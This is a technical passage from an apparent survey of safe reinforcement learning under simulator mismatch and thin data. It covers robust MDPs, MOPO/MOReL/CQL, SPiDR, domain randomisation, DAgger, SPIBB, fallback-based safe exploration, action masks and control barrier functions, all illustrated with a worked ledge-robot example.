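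### Ordinary learning in a wrong simulator

To use the 2005 methods, a program needs the transition probabilities at the centre of the set. Many simulators don't provide them and only produce a next state when asked. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, adapted Q-learning to this case. Written in terms of reward, their method moves the estimate for each simulated step towards

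r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − γσ,

where σ is the most by which any permitted shift in the probabilities could lower the expected value of the next state. Without σ, this is ordinary Q-learning.

Roy and colleagues proved that ordinary Q-learning in the same simulator may not find the robust values, and that the gap can be as large as the largest robust value. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that it can converge to policies that may be arbitrarily worse than the best one. But the proof concerns the estimated values, not the return that the ordinary policy loses in the real environment. At the ledge, the ordinary value is 8.9 and the robust value is 4.5, a gap of 4.4. With rates of 4% and 8%, the gap would be the same, but both methods would take the long route.

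The robust method has its own guarantee, but it is weak for rare accidents. Suppose the simulator's fall rate is 1% and the designers allow the true rate to differ from it by up to four percentage points. The range then runs from −3% to 5%, and the learner can't exclude the impossible negative rates because it isn't given the 1% figure. Roy and colleagues measure this excess by a number β, here 0.06. They prove that the error in the learned values is at most γβ / (1 − γ(1 + β)) times the largest robust value, provided that γ(1 + β) is less than 1. At γ = 0.9 this limit is 117% of the largest robust value, which is too loose to be useful. The actual error at the ledge is zero, because the worst case is a 5% fall rate, at the other end of the range.

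Roy and colleagues trained policies on disturbed versions of standard tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and tested them on the originals. The robust policies tended to do better as the disturbance grew, until the permitted shifts became too large and performance fell. The comparison used the best robust setting for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, since a designer working with a real robot can't try every setting first.

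### Robust limits on harm

A robust constrained MDP applies the same idea to safety costs. It requires

max over P in U of J_C(π, P) ≤ d,

so the policy must stay within its limit under every model in the set. With a limit of 2% on falls and fall rates up to 5% allowed, the robot can take the ledge on at most 40% of crossings, the same share as if the designers knew the true rate. If the set stops at 1.5%, the limit has no effect.

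Robust constrained MDPs are harder than ordinary robust MDPs because the worst model for return may differ from the worst model for cost. For the forest drone, a headwind might reduce return by slowing it down, while a tailwind might raise cost by pushing it into trees. A single robust Bellman equation with one minimum can't represent both. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods now have proofs of safety but are difficult to scale and make developers change much of their training software. Designers can also use an uncertainty set to build a shield that blocks any action that breaks the safety condition under at least one model in the set.

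### Pessimism about thin data

When a system learns from a fixed log, its uncertainty varies from place to place. The log may leave no doubt about the long route but contain nothing about the ledge. Three methods published in 2020 lower the score of actions that the log covers poorly, instead of searching through a set of models.

MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, trains a model on the log and subtracts a penalty from each reward in it:

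r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that action, and λ converts an error in probability into a loss of return. The penalty amounts to an uncertainty set whose width comes from u. Suppose the model puts the fall rate at 1%, and a fall lowers the return by 110 compared with a clean crossing, so λ = 110. If u = 0.04, the ledge scores 8.9 − 4.4 = 4.5, the same as when the uncertainty set allowed fall rates up to 5%. If u = 0.005, it scores 8.35, and the robot falls as often as it did with the set that stopped at 1.5%.

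The guarantee holds only if u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action. The total penalty along a run then covers the difference between the return in the model and the return in reality, so the penalised score is a lower bound on the true return. It also follows that, for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ E[Σ γᵗ u(sₜ, aₜ)],

where π̂ is the policy that MOPO finds and the expectation is over runs of π in the model. MOPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. Nobody can compute the true error from the log, so in practice MOPO trains several networks and takes the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts for the next state. Yu's team acknowledged that this estimate has no guarantee.

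MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead of a sliding penalty. It marks a state-action pair as unknown if any two of its models disagree by more than a set amount about the next state. In the modified model, an unknown pair leads with certainty to an absorbing state, which the system can never leave and where every step earns −κ:

P̃(halt | s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is unknown, and P̃(s′ | s, a) = P̂(s′ | s, a) otherwise.

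If the models disagree about the ledge, the robot learns to treat a step onto it as the end of the run. The guarantee requires the model error to be below some α for every state-action pair that MOReL accepts as known. The possible loss then includes a term in α that grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. Another term depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown pair, so MOReL won't find the best policy if that policy has to pass through unknown pairs early on.

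Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar and colleagues, needs no transition model. It trains the value estimates to minimise

α(E[Q(s, a)] under π − E[Q(s, a)] in the data) + ½E[(Q(s, a) − target)²],

where the target is the usual one for Q-learning. The second term fits the log. The first pushes down the values of actions that the policy prefers and pushes up those of actions in the data. For a single decision with a separate estimate for each action, the result is

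Q(s, a) = target − α(π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1),

where β(a | s) is the share of the data in which the system took that action. Take the log of 1,000 crossings, ten of them by the ledge, and suppose none of the ten ended in a fall. The target for the ledge is 10, which is far too high. For a policy that always takes the ledge, the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, the same as its concentrability coefficient. With α = 0.1 the estimate falls by 9.9 to 0.1, and the robot takes the long route. With α = 0.01 it falls only to 9.01 and the robot takes the ledge.

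Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value in the logged states. The proof assumes that, in each of these states, the policy chooses only actions that were logged there. If the log had no ledge trips, the guarantee would not apply and the estimated value could contain extrapolation error, although the penalty would still lower it.

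None of the three methods improves the model or the data. Chen and colleagues, who penalise disagreement between models in a similar way, add a second policy that collects data in uncertain states from which the main policy can recover. The second policy takes over for 150 of the 500 steps in a training run, and the designers remove it before deployment. This approach helps only where the system can safely experiment.

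### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The penalties in MOPO and MOReL work only if their networks disagree where they are wrong, but networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake. *COMBO* (2021), by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, describes uncertainty estimation with deep networks as difficult and often unreliable, and instead uses a penalty like CQL's on states and actions generated by the model. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lu, Ball and colleagues, compared the penalties then in use. An automatic search found settings that were very different from the hand-tuned ones and performed much better. This suggests that earlier developers had little idea how large the penalty should be.

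In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which left no model error to penalise. Performance should have improved according to the theory behind these methods, but the existing methods failed completely. They failed because they use short rollouts. Some states appear only as the last step of a rollout, so training never corrects their values, even though the values of earlier states depend on them. With a learned model, the uncertainty penalty had been holding these values down, more or less by accident. A method can therefore work well on a benchmark even if its uncertainty estimate doesn't do what the proof requires.

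### SPiDR on real robots

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, applies pessimism to safety costs rather than rewards. It builds on domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many simulators with different physical parameters. With randomisation alone, the policy can exceed a safety limit even when every simulator is almost right. Suppose one action leads to a state that is well rewarded but incurs a safety cost 55% of the time in every simulator, and another action does so 50% of the time, while the real figures are 60% and 55%. If the limit on reaching that state is 55%, training picks the first action, which exceeds the limit in the real system. This can happen however small the simulators' error is.

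SPiDR adds a penalty to the safety cost at each step:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λv(s, a).

To compute v, it runs the same action from the same state in several randomised simulators and sums the variances of the predicted next states. The penalty is based on a bound similar to the simulation lemma. The real cost return is at most the simulated one plus γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the simulated and real next states, where L limits how sharply future cost changes between nearby states. This again assumes smoothness, and the edge of a ledge makes L very large.

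If λv is at least as large as the mismatch term everywhere, any policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. As and colleagues prove a version of this condition that assumes the real system is close to the average of the simulators. Their bound includes an extra term for the remaining mismatch, which adding more simulators does not shrink. If no simulator includes an effect such as tyre slip, the simulators may agree closely and still be wrong.

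The hardware results are nonetheless encouraging. As and colleagues tested each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. On the Go1, the cost was the number of steps at which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where legs can collide. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within them. The car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the more cautious policies drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. Under a rival robust method, trained in a single simulator with its default settings, the Go1 followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while under SPiDR it completed them all.

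Two simpler remedies failed. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe. On the real car, a stricter limit in training lowered the cost, but not by enough, even when the limit was zero. This was partly because the training method could no longer find a policy that met the limit. Unlike SPiDR's penalty, which is largest where the simulators' predictions differ, a stricter limit applies the same margin in every state.

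The choice of λ weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no real-world data. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the limit. They point out that the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials are only needed to recover performance. But to choose a large enough λ, the designers again have to know roughly how wrong the simulators are.

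### Keeping a fusion controller where its simulator works

Sometimes experts already know where a simulator is inaccurate. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, ten thousand times a second. A tokamak is a fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. The simulator described the plasma's shape and position well in most of the conditions the researchers needed, but not all.

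They therefore used the reward and the rules for ending a run to mark the bad regions. A simulated run that entered one of these regions lost reward or stopped early, so training favoured policies that avoided them. The effect is similar to that of MOReL's absorbing state, except that physicists set the boundary, rather than basing it on disagreement between networks. The policy then ran on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in a range of shapes and also maintained two separate plasmas at once.

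A boundary drawn by experts can cover errors that every simulator shares, which a measure of disagreement would miss. But it covers only errors the experts know about. The designers of the ledge robot believed their figure of 1%, so they would have had no reason to mark the ledge.

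## How the training procedure reduces both faults

Designers who don't know where a simulator is wrong can still change how a policy trains in it. To deal with model mismatch, they can vary the simulator, let the policy adapt to the real system, or limit how much the policy relies on the model's predictions. To improve coverage, they can collect data in the situations the policy itself reaches. Where data remain scarce, they can keep the policy close to one they trust.

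### Varying the simulator

Designers can use domain randomisation, the basis of SPiDR, without SPiDR's penalty. *Physical AI* (2026) writes its objective as

max over π of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p,

where ξ is a set of physical parameters for the simulator and p is a distribution that the designer chooses. Common choices for ξ include mass, friction, the strength and delay of motors, sensor noise and outside disturbances, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). The real system may then resemble one of the simulated versions even if it differs from the designers' best guess.

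*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated quadrotor drone that balances a pendulum. One was trained with fixed parameters, the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten runs. The second policy earned slightly less reward during training (398 against 428) but more over 1,000 test runs with varied parameters (643 against 440). Neither policy was tested on a real drone, so the result shows robustness only to variations in the simulator.

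Domain randomisation optimises the average over the range, whereas a robust MDP optimises the worst case. Suppose the designers of the ledge robot draw the fall rate evenly from 0% to 3%. The average is 1.5%, so the ledge is worth 8.35 on average and the robot takes it. A robust MDP with the same range would use 3%, value the ledge at 6.7 and send the robot the long way. If the designers widen the range to 0–5%, the average rises to 2.5%, the ledge is worth 7.25, and the robot takes the long route under randomisation too. The robot's choice therefore depends on the distribution the designers choose, and they may have had no data to base it on.

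A range can also be too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports forward-speed errors of 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The policy trained on wide ranges had learned to be cautious everywhere. Some parameters may not be worth varying. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear real-world benefit from randomising motor gains.

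Designers can narrow the ranges by measuring the real system first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Offline domain randomisation fits the whole distribution p to a fixed set of real recordings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes work in which ranges estimated from real data also compensated for effects missing from the simulator. But the theory is limited. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that earlier work had not established whether the fitted distribution approaches the real dynamics as the amount of data grows. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that every known bound on the loss in moving from simulator to reality under domain randomisation assumes a finite set of actions, which excludes most robot controllers.

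Designers can also add real data to the training. *Physical AI* describes a study of a pushing task in which simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce. The gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew, and training on both together worked better than training on simulated data and then on real data.

### Adapting to the real system

A policy that can't distinguish between two environments has to use the same action probabilities in both. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by at least m in one environment and worse by at least m in the other. A policy that chooses action 1 with probability q loses at least (1 − q)m in the first environment and qm in the second, so it loses at least m/2 in one of them. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove this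 and point out that more data can't eliminate the loss. The same conflict arises for safety if the safe action differs between the environments.

Their remedy is to let the policy identify its environment. During training in randomised simulators, a network called an encoder reads a set of recent transitions and compresses them into a short list of numbers, z, which the policy receives as an extra input. After deployment, the encoder estimates z from N real transitions. Let ẑ be that estimate and z* the right value. If the policy meets its cost limit d when it has the right value, then its real expected cost satisfies

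J_C ≤ d + L·ε(N),

where ε(N) is the expected distance between ẑ and z*, and L limits how sharply the cost changes with z. The extra cost shrinks as the system identifies its environment. The bound assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the randomised simulators, so it doesn't cover an effect that all of them leave out.

For the ledge robot, z could be the fall rate. Crossings by the long route can correct a wrong estimate of z only if what makes the ledge dangerous is also present on the long route, for example if the wheels slip on both.

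Since ẑ is least reliable at the start, Han and Feng begin deployment with a cautious policy, based only on the upper part of the range of possible costs, and relax it as transitions accumulate. They use simulation to calibrate how much caution to apply. They tested the method by simulating deployment on a navigation task and a driving task, in 64 environments that differed from the training ones. The table gives the average results.

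| Training method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator setting | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Adaptation with initial caution | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

Every method had met the navigation limit in training. Domain randomisation helped in driving but made the navigation policy slightly worse. Only the adaptive policy stayed within both limits. Without the initial caution, its navigation cost started above the limit and fell as it gathered transitions, which is consistent with the bound.

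A related bound covers a mismatch that designers introduce on purpose. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train a policy for a quadrotor in a simplified model where the drone takes up any commanded tilt at once. On the full system, a conventional controller has to track those commands, and it lags. Suppose the policy's expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model is at most δ. The full system then stays safe throughout the run with probability at least

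1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, D is the limit on the total change in the commands over the run, and β is the error that each unit of change adds. α is the share of the error that remains from one step to the next, and L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's next position and speed. With δ = L = 0.01, e₀ = 0, β = 0.5 and D = 5, the guaranteed probability is 94% for α = 0.5 and 74% for α = 0.9. A better tracking controller therefore makes the same policy safer. The designers in this example know what their model leaves out, which is unusual.

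### Short rollouts and several models

When the policy trains inside a learned model, designers can limit the effect of the model's errors by starting rollouts from recorded real states and stopping them after a few steps. By Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, a model with δ = 0.01 is guaranteed to share at least 95% of its probability with reality after five steps, but only 37% after 100. Starting from real states also makes up for part of what short rollouts miss. A crash at step 50 can appear in a five-step rollout that begins at a recorded state from step 46. If the log contains no such state, the short rollouts can't reach the crash, so this remedy for model mismatch depends on which states the log covers.

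Designers can also train an ensemble of several models on the same data, each from a different random start. In the earlier example of a thousand policies with a true return of 8, averaging five models with independent errors would lower the highest estimate from about 11.2 to about 9.4. The real improvement is smaller because models trained on the same data share some errors.

Besides setting a penalty, as in MOPO, disagreement within the ensemble can show designers where to improve the model itself.

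### Repairing a model with human judgement

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting a learned model by asking people which of two predicted events is more realistic. Someone who could not demonstrate how to drive a robot can still see that passing through a wall is unrealistic. The question has to be about realism rather than success, because a person asked which run is better might prefer one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

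Let ℓ(σ) be the log of the probability that the model P̂ gives to a short sequence of events σ. The method treats the chance that a person prefers σ to σ′ as

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))),

and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences more probable. For single steps, this is just the ratio P̂(σ) / (P̂(σ) + P̂(σ′)). Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. It then implies that people prefer the realistic event only 25% of the time. When they prefer it every time, training shifts probability towards stopping.

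A preference carries little information. Models trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to reach about the same error as models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a model already trained on data and asks mostly about states where the three models in an ensemble disagree. With 1,600 labels, it raised the accuracy of models of 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of labels on evenly chosen states. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while questions about evenly chosen states made it worse.

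In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics supplied the labels instead of people, and the tasks were small puzzles and simple control problems. The tests measured the model's prediction error, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model still exploited it. Even with reliable human labels, the method would work better on gross errors than on wrong probabilities. A person can spot a robot driving through a wall, but can't tell from a picture of one fall and one clean crossing whether the fall rate is 1% or 5%.

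### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed for drift in behaviour cloning, asking the expert about the states that the copy reaches, is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It has three steps:

1. Record an expert's actions and train a first policy to copy them.
2. Let the policy control the system, and have the expert say what the right action would have been in each state it reaches.
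3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on laps driven by a person kept falling off, and adding more of these laps did not help because nearly all of them showed the same good driving. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each (about 1,000 data points per round), and it did not fall at all after 15. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The DAgger policy also got stuck, but it then received instructions for getting out.

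DAgger addresses coverage directly, but the policy has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them. This is harmless when a kart falls off the track in a game, but hitting a tree can damage a forest drone. Ross and colleagues let the expert take some of the actions during the early rounds, when the policy is at its worst. This makes data collection safer but yields fewer examples of the policy's own errors.

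### Harder conditions, chosen or gradual

Random variation seldom produces the worst conditions, so adversarial training uses a second process to choose disturbances that make the policy do badly, then trains the policy on them. This improves coverage of the disturbances the adversary can produce. The adversarially trained policies in Han and Feng's comparison had trained against disturbances to their observations, but they still exceeded both cost limits in the new environments. One comparison is weak evidence against a family of methods, and the disturbances may have been the wrong kind. But the difficulty is more general, since Go programs trained against adversaries have still lost to new ones.

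If training starts with very hard conditions, the policy may never learn the basic task. A curriculum begins with easy conditions and makes them harder as the policy improves. For walking robots, *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplies every randomisation range by a coefficient that starts at 0. The coefficient rises by 0.01 after each run in which the robot stays upright and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 metres per second, and falls by 0.01 after any other run. The full ranges apply once the coefficient reaches 1.

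Such a rule makes wide ranges easier to learn, which helps with both model mismatch and coverage. Designers who use one should check the coefficient's final value. If it stalled at 0.6, the policy never trained on the outer 40% of each specified range.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

When designers can't collect more data, they can confine changes to the parts of the task that the data cover. Safe policy improvement starts from a baseline policy and a log of its behaviour, and looks for a new policy that is very unlikely to be worse. The best-known method is SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. If the log contains fewer than N examples of action a in state s, the new policy must satisfy

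π(a | s) = π_b(a | s),

where π_b is the baseline policy. In each state, the method leaves the probabilities of these rare actions alone and gives all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

Suppose the robot's site has a third route, a gravel path with a return of 8.5. The log holds 1,000 crossings, and N is 100. By chance, none of the ten ledge trips ended in a fall, so the ledge appears to have a return of 10.

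| Route | Trips in the log | Estimated return | Baseline | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 700 | 8 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravel | 290 | 8.5 | 29% | 0% | 99% |
| Ledge | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Ordinary learning takes the ten lucky trips as representative and sends the robot over the ledge every time, for a true return of 4.5. SPIBB moves the robot from the long route to the gravel path and raises the true return from 8.11 to 8.46. The robot is no safer, because it falls about once in 2,000 crossings under both the baseline and the new policy.

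A variant allows the new policy to choose rare actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. If one of the ten ledge trips had ended in a fall, the estimated return of the ledge would have been −1 and the variant would have abandoned it. Laroche and colleagues have not proved that the variant is safe, but in their tests it was usually safer than the original method.

For the original rule, they proved that the new policy's return is, with high probability, at most a small amount ζ below the baseline's. The count this requires is enormous. In the form that *More for Less* (2023) gives, and leaving aside a correction for the improvement the model predicts,

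N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA · 2^S / q),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return and q is the accepted chance of failure. One of the test tasks was a grid with 25 states and four actions, with V = 1 and γ = 0.95. For ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the formula requires about 33 million examples of each action in each state. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

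Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is. They generated 100,000 random logs for each setting and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. On the grid, ordinary learning often produced terrible policies even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes determined their estimated value. SPIBB's worst policies performed close to the baseline or better, except with very small logs and low thresholds. A robust MDP did worse than ordinary learning because it kept the system in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal. In a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, a standard deep Q-learning method did worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB did better. Thresholds of 8 or more also improved the worst tenth of the policies.

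The method needs the baseline policy as well as its log, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for a baseline estimated from the data. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that the standard methods of this kind don't account for networks that learn their own description of the state, as most policies that use camera images do. In tasks with camera images, hardly any state occurs twice, so the designer must decide which states are similar enough to count together. Grouping the ledge with the ground beside it would give the ledge a high count even if the log contained few visits to it.

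### Approaching danger with a fallback

SPIBB learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't establish whether the ledge is safe, and collecting data from more ledge trips would mean more falls. Safe exploration methods are designed to collect such data while keeping harm within a limit. In one such method, a fallback policy that designers already trust takes over before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

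Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built a method called SOOPER on this idea. The fallback might come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it can be slow and clumsy as long as it is safe. Before each step t, the method checks whether

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗQ(s, a) < d.

The first terms are the safety costs of the run so far. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the system takes the proposed action a and then follows the fallback. It includes a penalty that grows with the disagreement in an ensemble of learned models. If the total is below the limit d, the system takes the action; otherwise, the fallback takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the system can take an action with an estimated discounted remaining cost of 5, but not one with 7. The system can therefore enter states that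 the fallback would have avoided, provided the fallback can still get it out within the limit.

The learning policy trains inside the learned model, where each simulated run ends when the fallback would have taken over. The policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can earn more on its own. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect informative data. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the policy kept incurring high costs and didn't learn to do without the fallback.

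They proved that the expected cost stays within the limit in every training run, with high probability, and that the average shortfall in return from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that:

- the fallback meets the limit under every model that the designers consider plausible at the start;
- the true dynamics lie within the models' stated uncertainty;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they change;
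- random disturbances follow a normal distribution.

In practice the method estimates uncertainty from the ensemble, which has no such guarantee. It still stayed within its limits on all five simulated tasks where the dynamics changed after the fallback was trained, including a walking humanoid and a race car. It also stayed within them when the researchers added random disturbances of a kind the proof excludes.

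In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The fallback came from a simple physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the fallback's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. A second test replaced the simulator with 25,000 recorded real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit.

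A car that slows down in front of a tyre can still return to safety, but a robot halfway along a ledge may not be able to, in which case the fallback can only help before the robot sets out. If the ensemble's predictions about the ledge are too uncertain, the check keeps the robot off it until evidence from nearby ground reduces the uncertainty. The limit also applies only to expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular states as future work. Their guarantee covers the learned policy together with the fallback and the switching rule, so it no longer applies if designers deploy the learned policy alone.

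## Restricting what the policy is able to do

Designers can also build the robot so that it cannot step onto the ledge, which means the policy doesn't have to learn to avoid it. The simplest restrictions are physical, while more elaborate ones are programs that limit which of the policy's commands reach the motors. These programs rely on a model of what is dangerous, so an error in that model can still cause an accident.

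### Hardware limits and action masks

Hardware can limit what a robot does under any policy, including a badly trained one. Two posts set closer together than the robot's width keep it off a ledge, and a gearbox that can't drive the wheels faster than 1 metre per second limits its speed. Such limits eliminate a hazard for as long as the hardware holds, even if the sensors fail, because the robot doesn't have to recognise the danger. But they can be crude, since the gearbox also slows the robot on open ground, where speed does no harm.

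An action mask is a software limit that can vary with the state. In each state s it has a list A(s) of permitted actions. It sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), with the sum over all b in A(s).

Suppose the policy chooses the ledge with probability 70%, the long route with 20% and the gravel path with 10%. A mask that forbids the ledge changes these probabilities to 0%, 67% and 33%.

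The mask works equally well at a fall rate of 1%, 5% or 50%, so the designers no longer depend on the fall rate, which their simulator had wrong. They depend instead on the robot locating the ledge. Suppose the robot misjudges its position on 2% of crossings, so that the mask doesn't apply and the robot takes the ledge. It then falls on 0.1% of crossings, compared with 5% for a policy that always takes the ledge. The mask reduces falls fiftyfold but doesn't eliminate them, and the number of falls again depends on the fall rate. The mask doesn't protect the robot from a ledge that is missing from the map.

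*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts methods of this kind by how they deal with an unsafe action. Masking removes it from the choices, replacement substitutes some safe action, and projection substitutes the closest safe one. All three need a model of which actions are safe, and according to the survey, provable safety is not achievable for systems without such a model.

### Projection onto a safe set

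A mask suits a short list of actions. If the action is a set of continuous quantities, such as a speed and a steering angle, the usual method is projection. When the policy outputs an action a, the system carries out

the action u in A(s) that minimises ‖u − a‖².

Projection changes a command only as much as needed to bring it into the safe set. If the policy commands 1.4 metres per second with the wheels turned 10 degrees, and the safe set allows any angle but only speeds up to 1 metre per second, the robot drives at 1 metre per second and keeps the wheels at 10 degrees.

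However, a projected action always lies on the boundary of the safe set, so if the designers have drawn the boundary slightly too far out, the corrected actions are in the strip that they wrongly marked as safe. A margin inside the boundary helps, but its size again depends on how large the error might be.

Finding A(s) is the harder problem. An action can be harmless now and still lead to a state where every action is dangerous, so the choice of A(s) has to account for later states.

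### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much room a system has left before an accident becomes unavoidable. Suppose the robot is driving straight at the ledge. Let x be its distance from the edge, v its speed and b the hardest deceleration that its brakes can deliver. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the room it has left is

h = x − v²/(2b).

The robot can still stop before the edge if h is at least zero. Distance alone would be a poor measure, because a robot 10 centimetres from the edge and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not fallen yet but can't avoid falling.

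The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of decrease, which means that h never becomes negative. If the robot accelerates at a rate u, which is negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Substituting this into the condition gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table shows the largest acceleration this permits at 2 metres per second, with b = 2 and α = 1.

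| Distance from the edge | h | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

At 5 metres from an obstacle, the policy may speed up. At 3 metres it may only hold its speed, and at 1 metre it has to brake as hard as the brakes allow.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. They define safety as forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. While the system runs, a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program balances the control goal against the barrier condition. When a learned policy is in charge, the program can pick the permitted acceleration closest to the one the policy commands, which projects the command onto a set of safe accelerations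 that changes with the state.

The choice of α sets how early the program intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters based on an invariant set typically step in only at its boundary, and shows how to turn such a set into a barrier with an adjustable α. With α = 4, the robot may hold 2 metres per second until it is 1.5 metres from the edge. It can still stop from there on dry ground, but if the ground is wet and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres and goes over the edge at 1 metre per second or more. With α = 1, it has to start slowing 3 metres from the edge, and it stops in time even on wet ground.

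A small α therefore happens to compensate for this model error. To guarantee safety, the designers have to either use the worst plausible braking in h or apply results that extend the theory to disturbed dynamics, such as those in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016).

In the braking example, full braking always satisfies the safety condition. In more complicated systems, the limits of the motors or brakes may leave no action that satisfies it, and then the quadratic program has no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derived tests that identify the region where a solution exists, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

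### Learning the barrier

Engineers can write down h for a braking robot, but often not for a more complex machine. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to represent h and several others to predict the next state. A laser range sensor labels nearby positions as safe or unsafe, so the robot doesn't have to crash to obtain examples. The planner then considers only action sequences that satisfy

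E[h(s′)] ≥ κh(s)

at every step, where κ is between 0 and 1. They used κ = 0.95, which lets the expected room shrink by at most 5% per step. If five attempts to find such a sequence fail, the planner ignores the task reward and looks for the actions with the largest safety margin.

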